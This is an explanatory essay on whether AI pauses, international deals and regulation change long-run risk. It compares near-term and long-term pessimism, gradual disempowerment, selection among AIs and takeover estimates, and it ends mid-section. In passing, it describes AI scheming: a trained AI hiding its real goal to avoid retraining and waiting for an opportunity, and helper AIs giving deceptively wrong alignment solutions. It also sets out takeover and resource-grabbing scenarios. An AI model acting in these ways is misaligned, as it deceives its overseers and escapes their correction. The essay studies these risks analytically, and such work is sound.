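# Pauses, deals and regulation of AI: whether buying time changes the long run

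## Two kinds of pessimism about AI and the measures proposed

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and politicians have argued over whether to slow or pause the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The proposals range from a company delaying its next model by a few weeks, to a legislature requiring tests before training begins, to the United States and China agreeing that both will stop for years. Each would buy time, and how much that time is worth depends on what one expects to happen afterwards.

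If AI eventually displaces humans, so that people no longer steer their own future, a five-year pause seems to give them only five more years before that happens. Those years would have some value, but advocates of a pause usually want more than a delay. To achieve more, a pause has to change what happens after it ends, and whether it can do so depends on which danger one is worried about.

### Near-term and long-term pessimism

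Near-term pessimism is the view that catastrophe or loss of control is likely in the years around the arrival of AI that outperforms top human experts. Long-term pessimism is the view that humans will probably lose control of their future over decades or longer, even if those first years go well. This could happen without any dramatic event, as AI takes over human roles in the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, a process called gradual disempowerment.

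In earlier arguments about AI, "near-term" referred to harms such as biased software, surveillance and lost jobs, "long-term" referred to the risk of human extinction, and people disagreed about which deserved the attention. Both kinds of pessimism discussed here are about losing the human future. They differ over when that happens and, more importantly, over whether there is a point after which people are safe.

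The difference is easy to miss because people in the field tend to give one number for everything, their "p(doom)". *Handing over humanity*, by the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), reports that many people in San Francisco put it at 10 per cent or higher. Scott Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, collected estimates from 2 per cent (the computer scientist Scott Aaronson) to more than 90 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist). Alexander's own figure was about 33 per cent, though he admitted to going back and forth on it more than he could justify. He thought it "more likely that we survive (at least for a little while)". Long-term pessimism is a view about what happens after that little while. Two people could accept his 33 per cent and still disagree completely about whether the other 67 per cent contains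 a good future or a slow displacement.

### Who holds which view

A person can be pessimistic about both periods, about one of them, or about neither.

The most famous near-term pessimists are optimistic about the long term. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers are trying to build AIs far smarter than any human and will probably succeed at some point. Current methods give people very little control over what such AIs would pursue, and most of the possible goals are bad for humans. Yet in *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that humanity is "broadly on a good trajectory" and that the future is likely, though not certain, to be wonderful if humanity avoids wiping itself out. They mostly do not fear a bleak or dystopian future.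 In their view, people who had much longer to prepare might even become able to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in practically every field) safely. For them, buying time can change the long run because the danger lies in a single transition, and a pause that gets humanity through it is worth nearly everything.

The MIRI authors disagree with the long-term pessimists less than it seems, because the two camps imagine different worlds in which the danger has passed. The MIRI authors are optimistic about a world that holds off building superintelligence until it knows how, but they do not forecast that all would be well if today's companies built it soon and nothing terrible happened for the first few years.

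Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is pessimistic about both the near term and the long run. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the computer scientist Boaz Barak that people will quickly lose control on the current path. "Handoverism" is the plan, or the expectation, that humans let AIs take charge. He thinks every alternative to a handover that people have suggested to him looks either worse or too unstable to last, and the one option he regards as less doomed is not to build superintelligent AI. On this view, a pause with a fixed end date is of limited use unless somebody comes up with a better plan during it, which he says would be really good.

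It is harder to find someone who combines near-term optimism with long-term pessimism. Teslo comes close. She objects that even in the happy scenarios, humans are well looked after but no longer direct their civilisation. She also takes extinction seriously, though, and writes that she does not know whether the handover will happen. An unnamed AI developer she quotes comes nearer to a forecast. He sees no outcome for humanity other than permanent disempowerment once superintelligence exists, though he fears extinction more. The view that the first years will go well and humans will then lose control is perhaps more common as an argument than as a settled prediction, but the argument may still be sound.

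Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is pessimistic about neither period, with conditions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts rather than argues that careful work can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. On the longer run, in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei calls turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea", which is a claim about what people should do, not a prediction of what they will do. The psychologist Steven Pinker is a more thorough optimist. According to Alexander's (2026) account of their exchange in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker regards his own contribution as a set of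 reasonable arguments that AI might not be so dangerous.

Someone's position on the two questions does not determine which measures they support. Amodei rejects pessimism but still wants to slow down, because he thinks the risks are small only if developers take the time to reduce them.

### Extinction, loss of control and loss of value

Writers on AI often fail to distinguish three losses, each of which can happen without the others. Humans might die out, they might survive without control of their future, or the future might lose what makes it valuable, whether or not humans survive.

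Some people think that humans could die out without any loss of value. Teslo quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who sees humans as an intermediate step towards their AI successors, and adds that this view does not seem common. If Davis were right, delaying the successors would be a loss. Most people would find the idea repellent, but anyone who claims that human extinction by AI would destroy all future value needs to answer it.

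Humans could also survive but lose control. In another essay that Teslo discusses, Alexander says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He expects that such a world would keep what matters without human control. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and she asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play. She could also reply that some people consider self-government part of a good life, so for them losing control is itself a loss of value.

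Finally, the future could lose its value even if humans survive and some of them stay in charge. A small group might use AI to set up a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Amodei has warned of this, and he includes AI companies among the groups that might do it. A pause or law that left a small group in control of powerful AI might therefore lower the risk of extinction but raise the risk of tyranny.

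"Loss of control" also needs a careful definition. Amodei complains that people confuse AI governing the world with AI doing particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is fair, and Mowshowitz grants it when he notes that his own coding assistant already makes decisions for him. But Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds the two increasingly difficult to separate, and a long-term pessimist would say that AI that does enough particular jobs is in effect governing. A workable test is whether people could take a decision back from AI if they disliked the results. If they could not, then even if nobody seized control, they have lost it rather than delegated the decision.

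### Compute, alignment, self-improvement and hazard

*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. It is bulky and expensive, so outsiders can count and restrict it far more easily than ideas. Many proposals for a pause rely on this.

*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Alexander's 2023 essay illustrates how this can fail unnoticed. A developer trains an AI to make cake, but through a quirk of training it ends up wanting a certain arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies this want 94 per cent, and a useless crystal would satisfy it 99.9 per cent. The AI can work out that its makers would retrain it if it started producing crystals, so it keeps making cake and waits for an opportunity.

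Much of the dispute over near-term pessimism is about cases like this one. Alexander expected many generations of useful, more or less cooperative AI to come before any system that could kill everyone, and he thought they would help people solve alignment in time. He also gives the pessimist's answer, that some of these helpers would themselves be waiting and would hand over convincing but wrong solutions. A slower pace helps if there are honest helpers and people use the added time to work with them, though it helps less if nobody can tell which ones are honest.

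Alignment does not guarantee control, because even a perfectly well-meaning AI might be so much more capable than people that they could not overrule it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman therefore call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they also think it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

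*Recursive self-improvement* occurs when AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, which then speed it up further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says this has begun across the industry and is the main reason progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He is describing a partial form, in which AI does a growing share of the work but humans still direct it. In the full form, AI systems would build their successors with no human involvement, and a month's delay at the wrong moment might then make a large difference in capability.

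*Hazard* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability P of a catastrophe at some point in the period is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

The reason is that surviving a period means surviving every short slice of it. If the hazard is h, the chance of surviving a short slice of length t is about 1 − ht. The product of these chances over all the slices approaches e^(−H) as the slices get shorter, and P is 1 minus that limit. If the hazard is 1 per cent a month for a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 and P is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent. This is slightly below 12 per cent because the later months add risk only if the earlier ones passed safely. The 1 per cent is an assumption for illustration, since nobody has measured the hazard from AI.

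A near-term pessimist who is optimistic about the long run expects the hazard to be high for some years and then fall to almost nothing, so that H levels off and humanity has a real chance of never suffering the catastrophe. A long-term pessimist expects the hazard to persist. If it stays above some fixed positive level, however low, H grows without limit and P approaches certainty. The same formula applies to a permanent loss of control, although it fits a gradual loss less neatly because such a loss has no exact date.

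### The measures on offer

A pause means halting improvement of the most capable AI systems for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met, while pacing means slowing it. An international deal is an agreement between states, above all the United States and China, to accept the same limits on AI and some way of checking that each side keeps to them. Regulation is law that binds those who build or use AI, for instance by requiring audits or reserving certain decisions for humans.

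Pessimists in the first family disagree about unilateral stops. Alexander supports a negotiated global pause but opposes campaigns for companies and countries to stop whatever their rivals do. He fears that such campaigns would spoil the chances of a good outcome if the race went on anyway. Mowshowitz disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* ("SURA" is Alexander's abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), arguing that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

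As of December 2026, the steps under way are modest and largely voluntary. Anthropic has delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies that signed an accord with the White House have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The United States has also taken steps towards an AI incident hotline with China, a much smaller measure than a deal to slow down.

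The first question about any of these measures is whether humans would lose control in the long run even if the first years went well. If they probably would, the next question is what a delay is still worth. A company's pause or a national slowdown raises further questions: how much time it would really gain, what people would do with that time, and at what stage of AI development it would be most useful. A deal between states might not last, and its value also depends on what would happen when it ended. A law might slow the handover of decisions to AI or only add paperwork to it. Earlier moratoria on other technologies give some evidence of the lasting effects of such measures. Delay also postpones whatever good AI would do, so judging these measures requires deciding how much benefit is worth postponing for a given reduction in long-run risk.

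## Would humans lose control even if the first years go well?

Long-term pessimists expect humans to lose control of their future even if, in the first years, AI systems mostly do what people ask, no machine seizes power, and the economy grows quickly. They have to show that people could not get that control back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as surviving humans losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, with no realistic means of restoring it. A low score on the paper's scale of human agency, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), does not alone meet the definition, because it describes one moment and not whether people can recover.

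There are four arguments that the decline would both happen and be permanent. They rest on different premises, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### Institutions that no longer need people

States, markets and culture serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the dependence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent. The paper argues that humans could lose control without any AI scheming or disobeying, and its argument needs four premises. First, institutions serve people largely because of this dependence. Second, AI will become a cheaper and better substitute for people in almost every role. Third, deliberate controls such as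 voting will weaken once institutions no longer depend on people. Fourth, people will not organise in time to stop this.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for labour has taken about 60 per cent of it for over a century, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Anyone with a wage can buy a coffee, and farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they get paid. If AI does the work, most of the money no longer goes to workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to harder ones. The calculator did the arithmetic, for example, but somebody still had to know what to calculate. AI may take the harder tasks too. Firms that keep humans in charge of investment or purchasing would then lose to firms that don't. An AI worker is also easy to copy, and its employer pays no minimum wage or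 social security contributions. The shift may begin before the technology is ready, because few people will train for years for a job they expect to vanish.

Humans could lose control without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people stay rich through shares or state payments while their part of the economy, and their influence over it, shrinks towards nothing. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though entertainment is plentiful. Their paper includes a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads and then collapse before AI takes over the last tasks. The model is an illustration, but if it is roughly right, a decade of rising wages would be weak evidence about the decade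 after.

Governments have depended on citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence pushed rulers towards more inclusive institutions. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and so need their citizens' consent less. Revenue from AI companies could have the same effect. Automating the army and police would remove another check, because rulers who rely on human soldiers have to worry that they will refuse to fire on their neighbours. AI might also draft and interpret laws until nobody could follow them without its help, and elections could continue throughout these changes.

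Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, most likely because it had strong institutions before the oil arrived. Countries that enter the AI period with working courts and elections may keep them too. But Norway still needs human officials, soldiers and workers, so its history doesn't show whether democracy would survive if AI did those jobs.

Culture is a less obvious case. Kulveit and colleagues think of ideas and customs as competing to spread, and until now all of them have needed people to carry them. A creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on the harm. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read most of what circulates, an idea could spread because machines transmit it easily, whatever it does to people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot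 in 2023 and called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, which became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour even in models from other companies, though the harm was slight. They compare a milder future to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose art and storytelling are in some ways livelier than ever but who still have little influence within the surrounding states.

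Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these institutions to keep another in check moves the problem elsewhere. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens who lived on the payments would have less leverage over the state, and it would have more over them. If the state protects culture from AI, officials gain power over what people may say. If reformers give voters more power over the state instead, AI's influence on public opinion has more effect on government. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

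*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the spiral starts with culture. In its account, distorted values produce distorted politics, which leads to bad regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and distorts values again. It cites the effects of social media on elections and public trust as evidence that this has begun, although researchers still dispute how large those effects were. The spiral also doesn't seem to need a cultural change to start, since a company can replace its staff with AI just to cut costs.

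### Whether people would notice and resist

The most natural reply is that deliberate control need not weaken when human labour is no longer needed, because humans will still own the machines and have the vote. Shareholders can tell managers to use AI differently, and voters can change the law. The treatment of retired people gives this some support. They do no paid work, yet governments in rich countries pay them pensions and compete for their votes. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and it is not clear who would have a similar reason to look after humanity as a whole. Owners also have less control if they cannot follow what is happening to their property. And an AI legally barred from owning anything could still act through a person willing to lend it a name and a bank account.

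How much influence people keep in the long run depends a good deal on whether they lose it once or keep losing it. Suppose they lose 10 per cent during the transition because their AI systems serve them slightly imperfectly, and then keep the other 90 per cent indefinitely. If we instead assume that they lose 1 per cent of what remains every year, they keep 37 per cent after a century and 5 per cent after three. The argument for a single loss is that anyone who noticed an AI taking some influence for itself could train a competitor that took less. But no competitor may ever be perfect, buyers may settle for one that is good enough, and if AIs one day obtain legal rights, their owners can no longer simply replace them.

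People might also revolt. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of a gradual slide towards catastrophe include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out the feedback that would slow the slide. He finds it implausible, given history, that a society would put up no meaningful opposition. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it. People also react to what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and bring it down. Jedlička therefore thinks that expecting very powerful AI could be enough to cause a sudden break in society, the "social singularity" of his title, well before the technology arrives.

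He is right that most gradual scenarios include few strikes, political movements or conflicts, though Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice and coordinate, and give reasons why they might fail. The objection bears on their fourth premise and makes a smooth decline less likely. But a society that fights over AI would not necessarily end up in control of it, and its government could use AI to win the fight. Strikes and mass refusal also work best while employers and armies still need people.

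Another reply is that AI itself would help. An honest AI adviser could warn a legislator that a bill would leave the state no longer dependent on its taxpayers, and could help rival parties or countries work out a bargain. This reply too denies that people would fail to coordinate in time. It seems the most hopeful reply, since nobody who faced earlier slow-moving problems had such advisers. But people do not always act on good advice, as the response to decades of climate change reports has shown. The advisers also come from companies with a stake in the answer, and customers may prefer one that flatters them.

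### Models and measurements

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on that last point. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things about the world, let the AI make their moral judgements for them, or act against their own values. For example, if a developer wants to clear a forest, an assistant might persuade someone that the land is only scrub, talk them out of caring about it, or write them a public comment that misstates their position. Losing a skill does not count in itself. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has not lost control of anything they value.

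Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages and apparently sent them as written. Some later regretted it and said the messages were not really them. In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain, since the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed. Users also gave these conversations more approval than average, which is more worrying for the hope that AIs will be honest advisers. A model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

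Sharma and colleagues measure how conversations with AI can leave individual people confused, while Kulveit and colleagues fear larger changes, such as a state no longer needing taxpayers. Either could happen without the other, but the authors, two of whom worked on both papers, suggest a link. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, human influence will start to decline while humans still hold the jobs. This is still a conjecture. To track the wider loss of human influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the share of widely read material that humans create.

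The existing models of the larger process are mostly diagrams and stories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a flowchart that runs from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs, and finally people who cannot afford to survive. Since no single system or event causes the loss, the paper concludes that much of the protection has to come late in the chain, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. The flowchart leaves out the case where people can afford to live but have no say. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) covers that case with a scenario that assumes AI as capable as people at nearly everything. Governments keep rushing to visible emergencies while human participation in the economy slowly erodes, and after thirty years democracy survives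 in form only. The thirty years are part of the story and do not come from a model fitted to data. None of this work gives a probability that the process will happen.

### Competition and selection

Kulveit and colleagues rely on the idea that those who refuse to hand decisions to AI lose to those who agree. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explored where such competition might lead. He imagined some digital minds that spend part of their resources on art, play and friendship, and others that spend everything on work and on copying themselves. If these activities bring no competitive advantage, the minds that skip them multiply faster and can outnumber the others without attacking them. In a bleaker version, minds outsource one mental function after another to more efficient software until the economy carries on with no conscious beings left.

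Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies evolutionary theory to AI companies and armies. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that traits carry over from one generation to the next, and that some variants spread more than others. AI meets these conditions because many developers build many versions, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. Hendrycks argues that selection may become the dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens safety measures, and that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if some developers manage to build altruistic ones.

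"Selfish" here refers to an AI's effects, not its motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as behaving selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent successors that people understand less well, because this reduces human control. In Hendrycks's own illustration, a company checks its AI's advertisements carefully at first. After a year without mistakes it stops checking, then replaces detailed instructions with vague goals, and eventually gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Another company tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law, which gives it more options than competitors that tell their AIs not to break it. The process could move very fast once AI systems build their own successors, because software can go through many generations in minutes, while human generations take decades.

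A small disadvantage is enough, provided it lasts. Suppose that countries which insist on human control start with 90 per cent of the world's resources, and that their caution makes them grow 3 per cent a year more slowly than the others. If s is the careful countries' share and d the growth penalty, then after t years

s/(1 − s) = 9 × e^(−dt).

With a penalty of d = 0.03, humans' share falls to 67 per cent after 50 years, 31 per cent after 100 and 2 per cent after 200, though they may be far richer by then than at the start. The starting share and the penalty are both assumptions, but any constant penalty eventually reduces the share to a similarly low level.

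The penalty probably wouldn't stay constant, because the cost of keeping ten billion people comfortable is roughly fixed. If AI makes the economy a thousand times larger, the same comfort takes a thousandth of the share it took before, and the penalty for providing it becomes tiny. If the penalty shrinks quickly enough, the careful countries lose some ground at first but keep the rest. So selection is a weaker reason to expect human poverty than it first appears, at least while the economy can still grow. It remains a stronger reason to expect loss of control, because a person who has to approve each decision holds up a fast economy more than a slow one.

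Selection can also work in people's favour as long as people do the selecting. Breeders have made dogs friendlier to humans than wolves are, and customers who drop unreliable AI products push developers towards reliable ones. This is an objection to Hendrycks's claim that selection among AIs tends to produce selfish behaviour. He would answer that customers select for what they can see, and that they can't tell a deceptive system that performs well from an honest one. In the optimistic story he tells for contrast, things go well partly because competition has ended, with a single company of trustworthy researchers dominating the market and deciding what nearly all human-level AI is like.

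### Keeping control for ever

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a more abstract argument, comparing lasting control over superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Safeguards would have to work forever against every system anyone builds, including systems far stronger than those they were designed for. No known safeguard is perfect, and one failure against a superintelligence could be final.

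If the hazard stays constant, eventual failure is certain, however small the yearly risk. But a constant hazard is a strong assumption. The table gives the chance of failure if the hazard starts at 1 per cent a year, again only for illustration, and then changes in different ways.

| How the hazard changes | Failure within 100 years | Failure within 1,000 years | Failure at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
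| Stays at 1 per cent a year | 63% | over 99.9% | certain |
| Falls slowly, to 1 per cent ÷ (1 + t/10) after t years | 21% | 37% | certain |
| Halves every 10 years | 13% | 13% | 13% |

When the hazard halves every ten years, the first decade adds about 0.072 to the cumulative hazard H, and each later decade adds half as much as the one before. H never exceeds 0.144, so the chance that control ever fails is 1 − e^(−0.144), or 13 per cent. When the hazard falls slowly, H equals 0.1 × ln(1 + t/10), which grows very slowly but without limit. Control is then certain to fail eventually, even though the yearly risk approaches zero. Humans therefore have a chance of keeping control permanently only if the hazard falls fast enough for H to stay finite.

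So the argument depends on whether anything would make the hazard fall that fast. It might fall if AI reaches a ceiling of ability, or if people agree to stop below some level. It might also fall if well-aligned systems guard against badly aligned ones and keep their lead. Yampolskiy in effect claims that nothing of this kind will happen, and arithmetic can't show whether he is right. Someone who thinks a constant hazard and one that halves every ten years are equally likely should put the chance of keeping control for ever at about 43 per cent. If a century then passes without failure, their probability that the hazard is falling should rise from 50 to about 70 per cent, because a century without failure is more likely if the hazard falls than if it stays constant.

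He also treats every failure as final. People have lost control of companies, armies and governments many times and regained it. Only failures that people can't recover from should count towards the hazard, and those may be much rarer.

### A smooth transition that still ends badly

Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, combines these worries in a scenario where the first years go nearly as well as optimists hope. He assumes that neither a global halt nor a globally controlled transition is politically possible, and that superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat nice. In his scenario, developers run many informative experiments on AI of roughly human ability, gain some control over stronger systems, and use those systems to build defences that catch any AI trying to improve itself without limit. The new economy starts with something like property rights, and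 Earth is a protected zone. But nobody fully solves alignment, so nobody can safely rely on the most powerful systems, and no single authority or coalition dominates.

Arnold guesses that most biological humans would still be gone 10 to 80 years later. Some might die or fail to have children. Others might become digital minds without quite having chosen to, or give up their humanity faster than they would like to keep up with the changes around them. He considers both his starting assumptions and the 80-year figure very unrealistic, and he has only moderate confidence in the conclusion. He is responding to people who imagine that the world will muddle through.

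His mechanism is mostly fast selection, along lines the economist Robin Hanson has explored. People can copy and modify digital minds. At least one lineage will decide to grab resources as quickly as it can, and one is enough. Eventually the spare matter and energy of the solar system run out, and after that a lineage can grow only by taking what others have. Since digital minds might think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, a few decades could contain thousands of years of their history. Even if the first generation cares about humans, later ones would have to care as much.

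Arnold gives an example from the video game Factorio, in which the player builds factories on an alien planet. He tried not to harm the native creatures, but the only oil he could find at first lay under one of their colonies, and he noticed how convenient it would be if they were gone. He eventually found oil elsewhere, though it took more effort. He argues that even a fairly decent player feels this pressure constantly, and that colonial powers with fewer scruples usually gave in to it. Vulnerable groups do sometimes survive. The Sentinelese, a small people on an island in the Indian Ocean, survive because India forbids visits and has little use for the island. Counting on the same treatment would be risky if AI-run industry had a use for most of the Earth's surface and no need for its air or fresh water.

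The range of 10 to 80 years is the weakest part of Arnold's argument, because it isn't based on any model or data set. Nobody knows how soon the resources would run short or how quickly the values of digital minds would drift. Forecasts this long are also hard to trust in general. Someone who watched the first steam engines pump water out of mines in 1712 might have foreseen mills and trains, but hardly the politics of industrial society. This uncertainty is as much a reason to doubt confident optimism as to doubt Arnold's forecast.

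### Ending the competition

Arnold concedes that superintelligent minds might see the danger and agree to stop it, though they would have to do so before the grabbing lineages became too strong, which at their speed might mean within a year. Both the selection argument and Arnold's scenario assume that rivals go on competing and nobody can enforce a rule. A stable settlement would make that assumption false. Bostrom similarly concluded in 2004 that, in some circumstances, only a globally coordinated policy could stop evolution from eliminating what people value. Such a policy would tax or forbid the behaviour that selection rewards. It would also relieve much of the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since a state that no longer fears its rivals can safely keep human soldiers and officials.

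A settlement would be difficult because someone would need the power to stop any dangerous replicator anywhere, permanently, and the judgement to leave harmless novelties alone. Hanson objects that such a power might prevent much worthwhile change. It could also become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. Because a settlement has to last, Yampolskiy's question applies to it too. It still has better prospects than an open race, in which each competitor has a reason to weaken its own safeguards, because the guardians could start with a large advantage and use it to keep challengers small. A settlement seems the most likely way to make the hazard fall fast enough, if anything could.

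A last reply is that humans will be replaced, but that this need not be a disaster because some successors might be worth having. The predictions would all still hold, so this reply doesn't help anyone who wants humans to stay in charge. To be worth having, the successors would also have to be conscious and care about something, and Arnold doubts that competition would guarantee this. A very capable strategist might have no experience of what it does, just as a calculator multiplies without any experience of multiplying.

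Honest advisers and a settlement seem the strongest of these replies, and they partly depend on each other. People would probably need good advice to design a settlement, and they would need it while they still had the leverage to insist on one. Ownership and voting rights matter mainly because they could preserve that leverage for a time.

### Christiano's estimate from 2023

Few people have estimated the chances of losing the future in ways other than an AI takeover. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, did so in 2023, and *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces his figures. He gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. AI takeover accounted for 22 percentage points, of which 15 came from takeover by systems that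 humans build and 7 from a later takeover, after those systems have built smarter successors without taking over themselves. Another 9 points came from most humans dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war. The remaining 15 came from other ways of ruining the future during rapid change, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people driving themselves crazy.

These are historical figures, and Christiano warned that they changed from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure. They also cover only the ten years after powerful AI, so they cannot settle the dispute over long-term pessimism, where the arguments above concern decades or centuries. He said little about what happens later, except that if nobody ever tried to prevent a takeover, he would expect one eventually with a probability of perhaps 80 to 90 per cent. He doubted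 that a world without any such effort could be coherently imagined.

The split is still useful. Takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 points, so on his figures, preventing it entirely would leave a 24 per cent chance of losing the future in some other way. That 24 per cent covers only the first ten years, before Arnold's replicators or a century of compounding losses would have had much effect.

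## What a delay is worth when later risk stays high

Judging a pause beyond Christiano's ten years requires some way to count what comes later, and a crude formula is enough to start with. Let d be the length of the delay in years, p the chance that humans get through the transition to very capable AI still in control, and r the yearly hazard of losing control afterwards. If nothing goes wrong during the delay itself, the expected number of years under human control is

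E = d + p/r.

The last term relies on the hazard being constant. People who face a 2 per cent hazard every year keep control for 1/0.02 = 50 years on average, but only if they come through the transition. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose that p is 0.4 and r is 2 per cent.

| Measure | p | r | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.4 | 2% | 20 |
| Five-year delay that changes nothing else | 0.4 | 2% | 25 |
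| Five-year delay that raises p | 0.7 | 2% | 40 |
| Five-year delay that lowers r | 0.4 | 0.5% | 85 |
| Five-year delay that does both | 0.7 | 0.5% | 145 |

A five-year delay that changes nothing else adds only five years. The same delay adds 20 years if people use it to make the transition safer, and 65 if they use it to make the world afterward safer. Doing both adds 125 years, much more than the sum of the separate gains, because a better chance of getting through the transition is worth more when the future after it is longer.

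The benefit of a safer transition is also limited, while the benefit of lowering r is not. Even if p rose to 1, an r of 2 per cent would leave people with 50 years on average after the delay. So a long-term pessimist should ask whether a pause would leave behind something that keeps r down after it ends, such as an institution or a way of checking AI systems' goals.

Someone who thinks nothing will lower r should value plain delay more, relative to everything else, than an optimist does. With r at 10 per cent, no delay gives 4 years, and a five-year delay that changes nothing else gives 9. Raising p to 0.7 as well adds only 3 more. The MIRI authors expect r to be close to zero once humanity is through the transition, so for them p matters far more than a few years more or less.

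### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is risk during the delay. If the hazard while people wait is h a year, some of them never reach the end of the wait. The delay then lengthens the expected future only if

h < r/p.

In the example, r/p is 5 per cent a year. If h is 1 per cent, the five-year delay that changes nothing else gives 23.9 years instead of 25. If h is 5 per cent, a delay of any length gains nothing, because waiting removes as many expected years as it adds. A pause that also improves p or r can still add expected years at a higher h.

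The formula also treats r as constant and known. If r falls fast enough to leave a chance of permanent control, E becomes infinite, and the useful comparison is between chances of permanent success instead of expected years. If r is constant but uncertain, E should be calculated for each possible value of r and then averaged. Suppose r is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 0.5 per cent. With no delay, E is 20 years in the first case and 80 in the second, so the average is 50 years. Putting the average r of 1.25 per cent into the formula gives only 32. A modest chance that the future is fairly safe therefore contributes a large part of the expected total.

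An expected value also does not show how uneven the outcomes are. The 20 years in the first row combine a 60 per cent chance of no years with a 40 per cent chance of 50 years on average. The formula counts every year equally, however many people are alive and however well they live, and gives no weight to years after a loss of control, even if people are comfortable. It also ignores lives lost while waiting for AI's benefits. The effective delay, d, is how much later the dangerous capability arrives, which may be much less than the length of the pause.

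### Why reducing a high risk may be worth little

The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses the same kind of arithmetic to argue more generally that a high estimate of the risk of human extinction this century tends to undermine the inference that reducing the risk has astronomical value. Many people who hold such an estimate make that inference.

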